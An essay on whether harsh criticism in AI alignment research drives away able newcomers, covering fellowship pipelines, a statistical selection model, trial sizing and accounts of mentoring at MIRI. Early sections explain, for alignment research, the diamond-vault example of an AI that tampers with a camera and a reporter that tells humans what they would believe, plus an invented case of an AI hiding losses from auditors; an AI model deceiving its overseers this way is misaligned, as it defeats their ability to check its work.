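# Does harsh criticism select alignment researchers for thick skin rather than ability?

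## The claim and how newcomers meet criticism

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of its early literature appeared on public forums, above all LessWrong, where anyone can post a proposal or reply to one, and the replies are often blunt. Some people in the field think harsh criticism has kept people with thick skin, who can go on working and posting after it, and driven away others with at least as much research ability. Harsh here means blunt, dismissive or hostile in manner. No published study appears to have followed alignment newcomers from their first criticism to their later work, so the evidence consists of individual cases and measurements from other professions.

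### Why critics attack proposals so hard

An alignment proposal is usually a way of training an AI system, together with a reason to expect the result to do what people want. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through an example from the authors' research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group in Berkeley. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. But some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good. The first proposal is to train an add-on, a "reporter", that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on simple situations where they know the answer, and they hope it will stay honest in complicated ones.

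It may not, because the reporter could learn to give either the answer that fits what the AI has worked out about the vault or the answer that a person watching the footage would give. These answers are the same on every training example (assuming the people make no mistakes), so success in training doesn't show which habit the reporter has learned. The answers differ only when the AI finds a form of tampering that no person would notice, which is the one case the reporter was needed for.

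ARC looks for such cases through builder-breaker review, in which one person proposes a scheme and another looks for a situation where it fails. The builder may answer that the situation is implausible, and the breaker then has to add details until one of them concedes. One surviving counterexample is enough to reject the scheme, even if the situation is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend this strict rule by arguing that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another.

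Here is an invented round, much shorter than a real one. The builder wants an AI that keeps a company's accounts without hiding losses, and suggests a second AI as auditor, which is rewarded whenever human checkers confirm a fault it reports. The breaker supposes that the first AI hides a loss in a way the checkers can't follow. They reject the auditor's report, so it gets no reward, and after enough rejections it reports only the faults people could have found anyway. The builder offers to give the checkers more time. The breaker replies that even a year wouldn't help, because the trick depends on something none of them understands, so the builder has to look for another scheme.

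The breaker could have added that anyone who had thought about audits for ten minutes would have seen this, and that the builder should read for a year before posting again. These remarks would have changed the manner of the criticism without strengthening the counterexample. The content is severe with or without them, because the counterexample shows that the scheme fails. In practice, the effects of content and manner are hard to separate, because a public and perfectly polite demonstration that one's idea cannot work may hurt as much as a sneer. Showing that manner is to blame requires comparing people who received the same verdict in different tones.

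It is also normal for a proposal to fail. Christiano and colleagues refute their own first proposal and then three attempts to repair it with better training data, yet they still expect some of the simplest approaches to play a part in practical work. A counterexample that defeats a newcomer's scheme is therefore weak evidence about the newcomer's ability.

Defenders of harshness start from the same facts. Time may be short, most early ideas fail, and a critic who softens the news of a fatal flaw with encouragement may leave the author to spend a year on an idea that can't work. This is a good argument for severe content, but it supports a harsh manner only if authors tend to miss or discount a polite refutation.

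### Four claims in one complaint

The complaint about harsh critique tends to arrive as a single thought, but it contains four claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Harsh critique drives people away.
2. The people it drives away are as able as those who stay.
3. The people who stay are more confident, more contrarian or better connected.
4. The field's research is worse or narrower as a result.

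A list of departures is not enough to show that harsh criticism drives people away. People leave every field, and many who post one idea on a forum would not have posted a second anyway. LessWrong's moderators banned one persistent critic amid reports that authors had left because of that critic. Even in that case, someone would have to show that those authors would have stayed if a milder critic had raised the same objections.

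Ability is harder to judge, because people who leave early leave almost no work behind. Someone who quit after one refuted scheme has only that scheme on record, as ARC's researchers would if they had stopped after their first. Asking those who stayed doesn't help much because of survivorship bias: any researcher who remembers a savage reception as useful is someone who got through it. Yet most of the dispute is about this second claim, concerning ability. If those who left were on the whole weaker researchers, harsh criticism did a useful job, though it caused some misery. If they were just as able, the field lost them and gained nothing. Which is closer to the truth depends on how strongly ability and thick skin are correlated.

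The third claim is hard to test with a personality survey, because alignment was an unpopular subject for years and the people who took it up may have been confident contrarians before anyone criticised them. The fourth claim also depends on what the people who were put off would have done, since the research suffers only if they would have done work that nobody else did in their place.

All four depend on a distinction between two ways criticism can change a group. It can change who is in the group, because some people leave or never join (a selection effect), or it can change the people who stay (a treatment effect). Suppose ten newcomers arrive and the four most diffident leave. The other six haven't changed, but the group is now bolder on average through selection alone. If all ten instead stayed and learned to sound bolder than they feel, a survey might find much the same thing. Selection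 is also harder to see, because it includes people who read a brutal exchange between strangers and decided never to post.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023), contains a clear report of a treatment effect at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation in Berkeley. Kwa recalls that his team's mentor became visibly distressed when he thought they had misunderstood something, and that the team learned to voice less disagreement. Kwa was still there, so no selection had taken place. He also says that another researcher later pointed out enough problems with the work that he would have left the project earlier had he heard them earlier. That is a point in favour of candour. It also shows that leaving a project may be the right thing to do, and is different from leaving the field.

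### How people enter the field

The number of people the complaint covers depends on where newcomers first show their ideas. The field is small and has grown fast. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment, has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are rough because the author estimated each organisation's staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. One commenter suspected an undercount of 50 to 100 per cent.

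Researchers now seem to enter the field mainly through fellowships, typically a few months of research under an experienced mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of what people have written about hiring in the field, gives an expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates of technical fellowships in 2026, and its author guesses at a few hundred more a year in policy and governance. One year's fellows would therefore outnumber everyone in the 2025 count of the field. Both figures can be roughly right if some people go through several programmes and many never find a post, but then a great many newcomers leave for reasons unrelated to criticism in comment threads.

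The best-documented programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security). It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort to that date, and has since moved to three cohorts a year. Applications rose from 878 to about 2,200 within three cohorts, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Most applicants in summer 2026 were rejected at an early, impersonal stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied, a language model screened them and scored the survivors against rubrics, and 804 reached the stage at which mentors reviewed applications. Mentors ranked 189 of those, and 126 received offers, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on still unpublished research to report that many other fellowships take fewer than 3 per cent. It also argues that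 programmes lose promising applicants for fairly random reasons, because reviewers have little time and even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well.

This filter is much larger than any forum and involves no harsh critique. Rejected applicants need some resilience to apply again, but nobody has publicly told them that their ideas were worthless. Any attempt to measure how criticism affects newcomers would have to separate the people lost to criticism from those lost to rejection.

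People who get in meet their first serious criticism mostly in private. MATS fellows see their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet a research manager. In many groups the mentors supply the project. In the largest shared group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch ideas, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Fellows in these groups are therefore probably working on a mentor's idea, and they don't have to defend it against strangers. Their work reaches a wider audience at a symposium at the end. Private criticism can also be harsh, as Kwa's year at MIRI suggests, but the audience is small and the mentor has reasons to want the project to succeed.

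Other programmes follow the same pattern with less money and lower barriers. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, offered more than 130 mentored projects in spring 2026 and did not require research experience. It had expected to accept over 200 people in the previous round. AI Safety Camp teams worked online on pre-selected projects from January to April 2026. University groups, where students read and discuss together, are often an earlier step. Kairos, which runs SPAR, supported 65 student organisers at 51 universities in autumn 2025, according to a mirrored copy of its website.

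The laboratories also have their own programmes for newcomers. Anthropic began its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. A September notice from USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, advertises five tracks for January 2027, with no doctorate, publications or previous machine-learning experience required. OpenAI's pilot, the *Safety Fellowship*, was due to start on 14 September 2026. Outside such programmes, laboratories often give jobs building safety measures into products to their existing engineers, according to 23 interviews that MATS held with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.

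Those interviews bear on two of the four claims. Interviewees said the strongest signal in hiring was having worked with the candidate, or a trusted colleague's recommendation, ahead of credentials and even publications. So if alignment researchers are well connected, hiring may explain it even if harsh criticism plays no part. The interviewees also described a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors. Where supervision is the limit, an able person who leaves frees a place for another able person, so the field's research suffers less than it would if the place stayed empty. The damage would be greater if the person who left had an unusual idea that no mentor was going to propose.

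Newcomers face public criticism most directly when they post their own proposals on a forum. Open contests fall between this and the mentored programmes. In early 2022, Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to submit solutions to the diamond problem and related problems, and received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, while the other 141 received nothing. Entrants had one advantage over forum posters, since a good attempt could earn money even though nobody had solved the problem.

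Nobody seems to have counted how many people enter the field through forum posts, now or around 2020, so the size of the shift away from that route is a matter of judgement, though its direction is fairly clear. MATS began only in 2021, and most of its fellows do experimental work: of the 126 people with offers in summer 2026, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 36 the theory track, with some choosing both. Few fellows need to start by publishing a complete alignment scheme and waiting for someone to break it. The complaint about harsh critique therefore probably applies to a smaller share of newcomers than it did around 2020, though perhaps not to a smaller number, because the field has grown so much.

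Attrition after a fellowship also leaves little room for harsh criticism to select researchers, at least at MATS. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, so criticism can explain the absence of at most a quarter, some of whom surely left for money, family or another subject. But MATS is prestigious, and its alumni had passed a severe selection before they began. The people still most exposed to harsh criticism are those who write up their own ideas without a mentor, including some whom the fellowships rejected. A public thread may be the only feedback they get. If they stop after the first one, they will not appear in the field's headcount or in any programme's alumni figures.

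## A worked model of who stays and who leaves

Suppose 1,000 newcomers each post a first alignment proposal, all receive harsh criticism, and 500 never post again. The 500 who left may be the least able, the most able, or a representative sample of the whole group. A small statistical model shows what each outcome would require. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured any of them for alignment researchers.

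### Ability, tolerance and staying

Each newcomer in the model has two scores. Ability (A) is the capacity to produce good alignment research, and tolerance (T) is thick skin. Both scores follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. On each score, about two thirds of newcomers are within one SD of the average. Someone with an ability of 1 is more able than about 84 per cent of newcomers. For now, the model treats ability and tolerance as unrelated.

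A third score, S, adds up everything that decides whether a person continues, including ability, tolerance, savings, friends in the field and luck. It also follows the standard normal distribution. A newcomer stays if S exceeds a cutoff c, and a harsher reception means a higher cutoff. The correlation between S and ability is r_A, and the correlation between S and tolerance is r_T.

On average, the people who stay then exceed the newcomers as a whole by

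- r_A × λ(c) in ability, and
- r_T × λ(c) in tolerance,

where λ(c) = φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)).

Here φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff and Φ(c) is the share of newcomers below the cutoff, so 1 − Φ(c) is the share who stay. The ratio λ(c) is the average value of S among those who stay. On average, newcomers with S one unit higher have r_A units more ability and r_T units more tolerance, so both gains are multiples of λ(c). If half the newcomers leave, the cutoff is 0 and λ(c) is 0.399 / 0.5, or 0.80.

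Now let r_A be 0.3 and r_T be 0.6. The stayers then average 0.24 SD above the newcomers in ability and 0.48 SD above them in tolerance. One precise reading of "thick skin rather than ability" is that r_T exceeds r_A. In this sense the complaint is true of the example, even though the people who stayed are abler on average than those who left. The stronger claim, that criticism drives away people just as able as those who stay, requires r_A to be 0, so showing that r_T exceeds r_A doesn't establish it.

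Although the averages don't show it, a newcomer of average ability can be more likely to stay than a much abler one. A newcomer of average ability who is one SD above average in tolerance has a 79 per cent chance of staying, compared with 50 per cent for one who is two SDs above average in ability but one SD below average in tolerance.

The model covers selection only. It leaves out treatment effects, so each person's ability stays fixed.

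### What the field loses

Suppose first that leaving has nothing to do with ability. The 500 who remain are then as able on average as the original 1,000. But if the field has funding or supervision for just 50 researchers and picks the best, it still fills all 50 places, with weaker researchers than before. The best 50 of 1,000 average 2.06 SD above the mean in ability, and the best 50 of 500 average 1.75.

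If the later selection is perfect, no early filter can improve on choosing from everyone, even if it favours ability. With r_A at 0.3, the best 50 of the 500 stayers average about 1.94, which is better than 1.75 but still below the 2.06 from choosing among all the newcomers. The early filter removes about 13 of the 50 most able newcomers, and the weak ones it removes would have been rejected later anyway.

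The best argument for an early filter is that real selectors make mistakes. Suppose the later judges' scores correlate only 0.5 with ability. Choosing the top 50 of all 1,000 newcomers by score gives an average ability of 1.03. If a filter with r_A at 0.3 has already removed half the newcomers, choosing the top 50 of the rest gives 1.07. This small gain arises because a poor candidate must now pass two weak tests to get a post.

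| Early filter | Best 50, perfect later selection | Top 50, later score correlating 0.5 with ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (1,000 remain) | 2.06 | 1.03 |
| Half leave, unrelated to ability | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Half leave, r_A = 0.3 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

This filter helps a little if the later score's correlation with ability is below about 0.6, and does harm if it is above that.

Scarce reviewing time can also justify a filter. If mentors can read only 500 applications and would otherwise pick them at random, a filter with r_A at 0.3 raises the best 50 from 1.75 to 1.94. But any filter with the same r_A would do as well, and MATS already screens its applicants without harsh criticism. Anyone defending harsh criticism on these grounds would have to argue that it sorts people better than a quick, civil alternative.

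Adding a screening stage can make the outcome worse even when the new stage measures quality well. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) describes a government that can give a preventive treatment to only 5 per cent of a population. People's risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a test measures it with an error of up to 0.25 either way. The government can treat the top 5 per cent on this test, or it can send the top 10 per cent to a more accurate second test, with an error of up to 0.2, and treat the higher-scoring half. Using the first test alone works better on average. Adding the second test means admitting some people the first would otherwise have rejected, so that there are more people to choose from. The second test then scores everyone afresh and mistakes some of these extra people for high-risk ones.

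The order reverses when places are plentiful, such as when the government can treat more than 70 per cent of people. A long series of lenient stages also comes close to perfect selection. Lagziel and Lehrer point out that requiring approval from two judges amounts to a two-stage screen, as in recruitment and peer review. A forum thread followed by a fellowship application has much the same form, and fellowships take few people. Their proofs assume that scores have upper and lower limits, which bell curves don't, and that each stage ignores earlier scores. So their result doesn't apply directly to the model here, but it undermines the intuition that adding a hurdle can only raise the standard.

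### Two groups with different tolerance

A filter on tolerance also changes the field's makeup when groups differ in tolerance. Suppose two groups have equal ability, one is 0.5 SD less tolerant on average, and staying depends only on tolerance. If the cutoff is the more tolerant group's average, 50 per cent of that group stay and 31 per cent of the other. If the cutoff is 1 SD higher, 15.9 and 6.7 per cent stay. The more tolerant group goes from 1.6 times as likely to stay to 2.4 times. On a bell curve, a fixed difference in averages produces a larger ratio further above the average, so the harshest forums would show the widest relative gaps.

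The effect is smaller if other things also decide who stays. With r_T back at 0.6, a cutoff at 0 keeps 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of the other, and a cutoff at 1 keeps 15.9 and 9.7 per cent, so the ratio between the groups rises from 1.3 to 1.6. Criticism could also fall more heavily on one group, which would have the same effect as a difference in tolerance. Economists have measured this imbalance in seminars and peer review, as discussed below.

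Giving both groups the same chance of staying need not lower the average ability of those who stay. If ability helps people stay even slightly, those who only just stay are abler on average in the less tolerant group than in the other, because ability or something else had to make up for their lower tolerance. Keeping a few more people from the less tolerant group and a few fewer from the other would therefore raise average ability.

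*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Selectors see only rough estimates of quality at the first stage and true quality at the second, and the estimates are noisier for one group. A fairness rule at the first stage, such as passing equal shares of each group, improves the final selection compared with ignoring group membership whenever that stage keeps more than half the candidates or very few of them. The groups differ in how noisy their estimates are, not in how well they tolerate criticism, so the finding supports the general point but not the numbers above.

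### Why the people who stay mislead

Survivorship bias also prevents us from settling the question by checking whether, among established researchers, the thick-skinned ones do better work.

In the example, ability and tolerance are unrelated among newcomers, and each helps a person stay. People with little tolerance need something else, often ability, to reach the cutoff. Stayers one SD below average in tolerance are, on average, 0.50 SD above average in ability, compared with 0.15 SD for stayers one SD above average in tolerance. Thin-skinned stayers therefore tend to be abler, and the correlation between the two traits among stayers is about −0.13. It would be −0.47 if ability and tolerance counted equally and luck played no part.

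In the model, tolerance has no effect on research, and most sensitive people leave. An observer who sees only the people who stay could wrongly conclude that thick skin makes people worse at research, perhaps because they stop listening. The observer could also wrongly conclude that sensitive people cope well with harsh criticism, because the sensitive people who stay are so good.

Psychologists have met the same puzzle with intelligence and conscientiousness (the tendency to be organised and hard-working), which sometimes correlate negatively. One explanation is compensation, in which less intelligent people become more methodical to keep up. *Intelligence, Personality and Tolerance of Ambiguity* reviews this explanation alongside work arguing that the true relation may be zero or positive, and that selected research samples have sometimes made it look negative. For example, a university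 admits people who are clever, diligent or both, so its less clever students tend to be more diligent.

*Is There Evidence for Intelligence-by-Conscientiousness Interaction in the Prediction of Change* reports the same suggestion, that the link would vanish in samples not selected for academic achievement. It adds that this explanation still needs diligence to make up for lower intelligence during selection. In the model above, tolerance makes up for lower ability in the same way. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled 369 samples with some 345,000 people and found a correlation of 0.01 between conscientiousness and general mental ability, which fits the selection account. But in their smaller set of studies on fluid ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), the correlation was −0.11, so selection may not explain the whole link.

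Studying only the alignment researchers who stayed can't reveal r_A. Someone has to record newcomers' ability before they face criticism, and then see who stays.

### Is tolerance part of ability?

A defender of harsh criticism can object that the model treats thick skin and ability as separate traits. Most research ideas fail, and a person who gives up after one bad week will not produce good work, however clever they are. On this view, thick skin is part of what makes a researcher able, so selecting for it partly selects for ability.

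The model can accommodate this by letting A and T correlate among newcomers, with correlation ρ (rho). If ability has no direct influence on staying and r_T is again 0.6, then r_A equals ρ × 0.6, because able people stay more often only insofar as they are also more tolerant. If ρ is 0.5, r_A is 0.3 and the stayers gain 0.24 SD in ability, as in the first example, though nobody stayed because of their ability. If ability also helps directly, the two effects add. A direct effect of 0.3 plus the 0.3 through tolerance makes r_A 0.6 and doubles the gain in ability to 0.48 SD.

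So a strong enough correlation would make harsh criticism a fairly good, though indirect, test of ability. When ability matters only through tolerance, r_A stays below r_T unless the two traits are perfectly correlated, and harsh criticism still drives out some able people with thin skin. A positive ρ would also be hard to notice from inside the field. If ρ were 0.3 among newcomers, with direct effects on staying of 0.3 for ability and 0.6 for tolerance, it would shrink to about 0.12 among those who stayed.

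The result then depends on the size of ρ, which is probably small, judging by the closest available measurements. Stanek and Ones report correlations between general mental ability and several traits that resemble tolerance. For neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety and low mood, the average correlation is −0.07 over 571 samples. For persistence it is 0.03, and for stress tolerance 0.07. If ρ were 0.07 and staying depended on tolerance but not directly on ability, the stayers would average only 0.03 SD higher in ability than the newcomers.

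Some neighbouring traits show stronger links. An uneven temper correlates −0.24 with general mental ability, and industriousness 0.27. Either side could support its case by choosing the trait after seeing the numbers, but even a correlation of 0.24 would raise the stayers' average ability by only 0.12 SD. The larger weakness is that mental ability is a poor stand-in for alignment research ability, which also takes judgement about which problems matter and, on the objector's own account, persistence. So although these figures are evidence against the idea that clever people are generally hardier, they can't show that good researchers are no hardier than bad ones.

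The objection also conflates tolerating failure with tolerating insults. Any alignment researcher has to tolerate failure, because a counterexample refutes a proposal however politely it is delivered. But a field could do without insults, so tolerating them doesn't have to be a requirement.

The two capacities probably go together to some extent, but a person can have one without the other. One newcomer might be happy to see ten of his schemes fail, yet leave because strangers are contemptuous. Another might shrug off contempt because he doesn't take criticism seriously, and so never notice that his scheme has failed. If enough newcomers were like him, ρ would be negative for tolerance of contempt. If ρ were −0.2, and staying again depended on tolerance and not directly on ability, the stayers would on average be about 0.10 SD less able than all newcomers.

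The objection still has some force for alignment work that involves persuading hostile or indifferent people, at a laboratory or in a government. Someone who can't bear rudeness will be bad at that work, so thick skin is a real qualification for it. The argument is much weaker for theoretical research done mainly among colleagues, where people need thick skin mostly because their colleagues are harsh. Evidence that persistence predicts success elsewhere, among army cadets for instance, is about enduring hardship or failure, and only indirectly about enduring contempt.

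### How large a decisive test would be

A randomised trial would be the cleanest test. Newcomers would submit proposals, reviewers would write their verdicts, and each author would randomly receive either a harsh or a civil version with the same technical content. A year later, the organisers would check which authors were still working on alignment. Few people would approve of assigning harsh reviews to newcomers at random, but a forum could take criticism that was already harsh and, with the critics' consent, soften a randomly chosen half of it.

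Say that 60 per cent of authors stay after civil criticism and 50 per cent after harsh criticism. The standard formula for the number of people in each arm, meaning each of the two groups, is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The middle bracket measures the chance variation in two such percentages, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. The trial plan *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)* makes nearly the same calculation for a fertility treatment expected to raise success from 40 to 50 per cent. It gets 388 per arm and raises this to 430 to allow for dropouts.

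A trial with 770 newcomers could show whether a harsh tone drives people away. A large forum or a group of fellowship programmes could run one, but it would not settle the main dispute because it would not show whether the people driven away are able. For that, the organisers would have to score every newcomer's ability before the criticism and compare the effect of tone in the abler half with its effect in the less able half. If harshness cut retention from 60 to 55 per cent among the abler half and from 60 to 45 per cent among the rest, its defenders would have a case. Equal drops would support the complaint that harshness selects for thick skin rather than ability, and a larger drop among the abler half would be worse than most critics of harshness claim.

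Detecting a 10-point difference between the two halves' effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point overall effect. Each half contains half the sample, which doubles the variance (the squared SD) of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain*, a comparison of rest and exercise, cites the same fourfold rule and calls its own sample clearly underpowered. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, a trial sized for its overall effect is generally large enough to detect a subgroup difference twice as large as that effect. This is consistent with the fourfold rule because doubling a difference cuts the required sample to a quarter.

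The trial would therefore need about 1,540 people per arm, or 3,080 in total. That is more than all the technical fellowship graduates expected in 2026, and few of those graduates will have had a proposal criticised in public.

Many people care less about the more able half than about the very best, and comparing groups of uneven size is less precise, so the study would need even more people. Comparing the most able tenth with everyone else would require about 4,300 per arm. Medical researchers, who have far more subjects to draw on, often don't test whether a treatment's effect differs between groups. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* lists four reviews of published trials, in which between 6 and 43 per cent of trials reported a formal test of this.

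The other difficulty is that nobody can measure a newcomer's research ability accurately from one proposal. If the organisers' scores correlated 0.5 with true ability, they would put a third of people in the wrong half of the ability ranking, and a true difference of 10 points would appear as 3.3. The trial would then need nine times as many people, nearly 14,000 per arm or about 28,000 in all. That is about 25 times the AI safety field's estimated headcount in 2025.

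## Mentoring and technical arguments at MIRI

Nobody has run a trial like that, so the evidence from inside alignment research consists of people's recollections. The fullest accounts concern MIRI and Nate Soares, its executive director until 2023. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Thomas Kwa recalls a year on a team that Soares mentored. So many of the comments were about Soares that a moderator moved them to a separate LessWrong thread, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* (2023), where former staff, other researchers and Soares gave their accounts.

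### A year under one mentor

Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full time until March and quarter time after that. He started alongside Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three others joined later, ending with Jeremy Gillen in May. Soares mentored them loosely. They talked to him for about four hours a day during one week out of every six. Kwa thought a short weekly meeting would have given them better feedback, but Soares said this would be harder for him.

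They began with the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations while its good behaviour doesn't. They then moved to the more abstract question of how an idealised goal-seeking mind thinks. They typically dropped a problem after a few days or a few months because they found it intractable or irrelevant. Kwa was disappointed with what they produced.

Kwa puts part of the blame on communication. He says Soares would state views that were far from obvious as though they were obvious, without really explaining them. The team's growing reluctance to disagree, which Kwa traces to Soares's visible distress, also hurt the research. Kwa disagreed with Soares on many points and thought Soares could probably persuade him on about a third of them, but he was afraid to raise them all. Most of those arguments never took place, so neither man could find out where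 he was wrong.

Kwa's other explanations would apply even under a gentle mentor. The team was inexperienced. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had done more than a year and a half of research. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas to himself because he thought they might help others build more powerful AI, and the team needed his approval to release anything he did share outside the project. Because they were there to learn his way of thinking, they could hardly tell which ideas were their own to publish, and checking would have meant a long conversation each time. Finally, Kwa wanted concrete problems. He argues that people learning a skill should choose tasks they can manage at least half the time, and the team's success rate was lower than that.

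Soares remembers instead that Hebbar asked him to mentor the group, and that he was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much time, so they settled on occasional attention. He also says he would have been running small experiments on language models himself if he had seen a way to solve alignment with them. Kwa once asked which side projects Soares would approve of, and worked on two of them on and off for months. Soares made clear only afterwards that he had never been excited about either. Kwa might have saved those months if Soares had been blunter at the start.

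Kwa's teammates also had Soares as a mentor but came away with different opinions. Gillen says he learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He thinks communication problems made the project take about twice as long. But he found Kwa's frustration odd, because much of what they were there to learn was how to turn vague confusion into concrete problems. Hebbar was still excited about a line of research that he says he would not have found without Soares. He says he is more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems.

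Barnett's view fell in between. In *Related Discussion* he describes questions that set off a rant and left him feeling stupid for asking. He thinks Soares could have given essentially the same feedback without making people feel bad. But he would join the project again, and he credits Soares's mentoring with most of what he learned.

Fit between mentor and student may partly explain what looks like thick skin in this team. Gillen liked vague problems and got on well with Soares, while Kwa wanted tractable problems and did not get on well with him. A comment that the replies attribute to Gillen describes its writer as unusually compatible with Soares emotionally.

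### Two people who say his manner put them off

Alex Turner had worked on alignment for years when he talked privately with Soares for about an hour and a half in July 2022. He says the conversation ended his enthusiasm for dealing with MIRI's circle and "punctured my excitement for doing alignment theory". He objects to aggression, which he distinguishes from criticism. According to Turner's notes, Soares repeatedly said he had not yet ruled out some uncharitable explanation of how Turner was reasoning. Soares himself writes that an onlooker would have seen him frustrated, with a raised voice, and mean in several of his replies.

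Turner adds that he was cooperative in the first half of the conversation and felt steamrolled. In the second half he treated it as a sparring match, challenged claims he thought were shaky, and found the exchange fairly even. So harshness had a treatment effect even on an experienced researcher. Turner became more combative in less than two hours because it worked better.

Kurt Brown did office operations at MIRI as a contractor from September 2017 to June 2018. He describes Soares getting angry about groceries, lunch orders and a bicycle. After Soares had a flat tyre on the way to work, Brown started to say that he was having trouble with the pump. By Brown's account, Soares snapped "Learn!" and left the room. MIRI was ready to hire Brown full time, but he backed out for several reasons, including Soares's conduct. Writing as KurtB, he says he isn't asking anyone to change their personality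 and mainly wishes he had been warned. He says he would have politely declined if someone had described Soares's temper when recruiting him and asked, "do you have thick enough skin to work here?"

Since none of this anger was about research ideas, it is weak evidence on how technical arguments select researchers, but it does bear on what thick skin is. Brown had been treated objectively more harshly in earlier jobs, including being shouted at by the founders of a start-up, and it had bothered him less. He had expected it there, and the company was in real danger of failing. At MIRI, everyone he respected praised Soares, so he wondered what was going on. In the previous section's model, each person has a single, fixed level of tolerance, but Brown's seems to have depended on what he expected and on what people around him thought of the man who was angry.

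Brown's account is also not fully independent of Turner's. Brown had kept quiet for more than five years, and says Turner's comment inspired him to write.

### Soares's replies and his defenders

Soares apologised to both men. He called Brown's stories accurate but incomplete. The operations team had been experimenting with doing small chores for everyone, and he recalls that they kept missing the deadlines they promised him. On the day of the flat tyre, he was late and sweaty from changing it. He says his outburst fell short of his own standards and that he doesn't remember wanting Brown to quit. Brown replied that these calm answers would give readers a false picture of how Soares had behaved at the time.

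Soares also says that he was frustrated in his conversation with Turner, but that the problem during the year with Kwa's team was despair. He doesn't recall losing his temper with the team, which he takes as a sign of improvement. He thinks some people find it painful to talk to someone who sees no hope in the conversation, and that academics avoid this by hiding their doubts or feuding. Manner and content are hard to separate in Kwa's case, because Kwa was reacting to a mentor's sadness, which a rule against rudeness wouldn't have prevented. But a commenter called Akash pointed out that academics often tell each other honestly that their work is hopeless and still leave the other person feeling respected.

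Other people had no serious trouble with Soares. The comment attributed to Gillen calls Soares about as respectful as Kwa. Kwa largely agreed, though he still found Soares difficult to work with. Turner himself says he talked to a range of current and former MIRI employees, and a "non-trivial fraction" of them had basically fine interactions with Soares.

They also disagreed about whether Soares had warned people. Soares says he took Hebbar on a long walk before they worked together and listed the ways it might be unpleasant. Hebbar didn't remember this at first, but according to Turner, he later thought it had probably happened. Soares admits he failed to warn the people Hebbar then hired, because he assumed Hebbar would do it. Soares had also begun a handbook on communicating with him, which lists lashing out and condescension among his failings. When Kwa's team asked for advice, someone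 who knew Soares gave them the handbook. Soares found that people made little use of it, and that lying on the floor during a tense conversation worked better.

One commenter who defended bluntness opposed requiring such warnings. The commenter would rather develop a thick skin than have norms that protect people from emotional hurt, because people could then shut down views they dislike by taking offence, perhaps sincerely. The commenter also argues that if blunt people have to warn others, people who object to tone should have to warn that they might silence someone.

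Another commenter made up an exchange that resembles a round of builder-breaker review. A critic points out one instance of a general flaw, and the newcomer patches that instance. The critic then asks them to stop patching and look for the general problem, and the newcomer feels dismissed. The commenter thinks the critic could have been more graceful but broke no norms.

But Turner asked for little more than the critic in this example provides. He wanted people to avoid overt rudeness without consent and to stay within two standard deviations of ordinary professional courtesy. If courtesy followed a bell curve, only about the rudest 2 per cent would fall below that range.

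Jacob Steinhardt, who says he has managed many researchers but knows little of MIRI's internal affairs, argued that tolerating outbursts harms an organisation because people who are afraid to cross a leader are less likely to give that leader useful feedback. Kwa's unspoken disagreements are an example, though his fear was of despair, and he doesn't mention outbursts.

### Warnings and hiring

Turner and Brown both say they would have stayed away if they had known what to expect. A clear warning would have spared them an unpleasant surprise, but it would also have left MIRI with applicants who were more tolerant of harsh criticism on average. One commenter in *Related Discussion* objected to this selection, calling "shaping hiring around social pain tolerance" a serious emergency for an organisation as small as MIRI. The commenter thought Soares should probably move to a role with fewer interactions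 and less power.

The strength of this selection is uncertain. Barnett would have liked a warning before he joined, but doubts that it would have changed the decision of anyone on his team. Warnings can also be about the wrong person. When Brown arrived in Berkeley, people eagerly told him how arrogant and difficult they found Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Brown then had five to ten brief conversations with him and found him neutral or friendly every time. A newcomer who believed the reputation might have avoided Yudkowsky for no reason.

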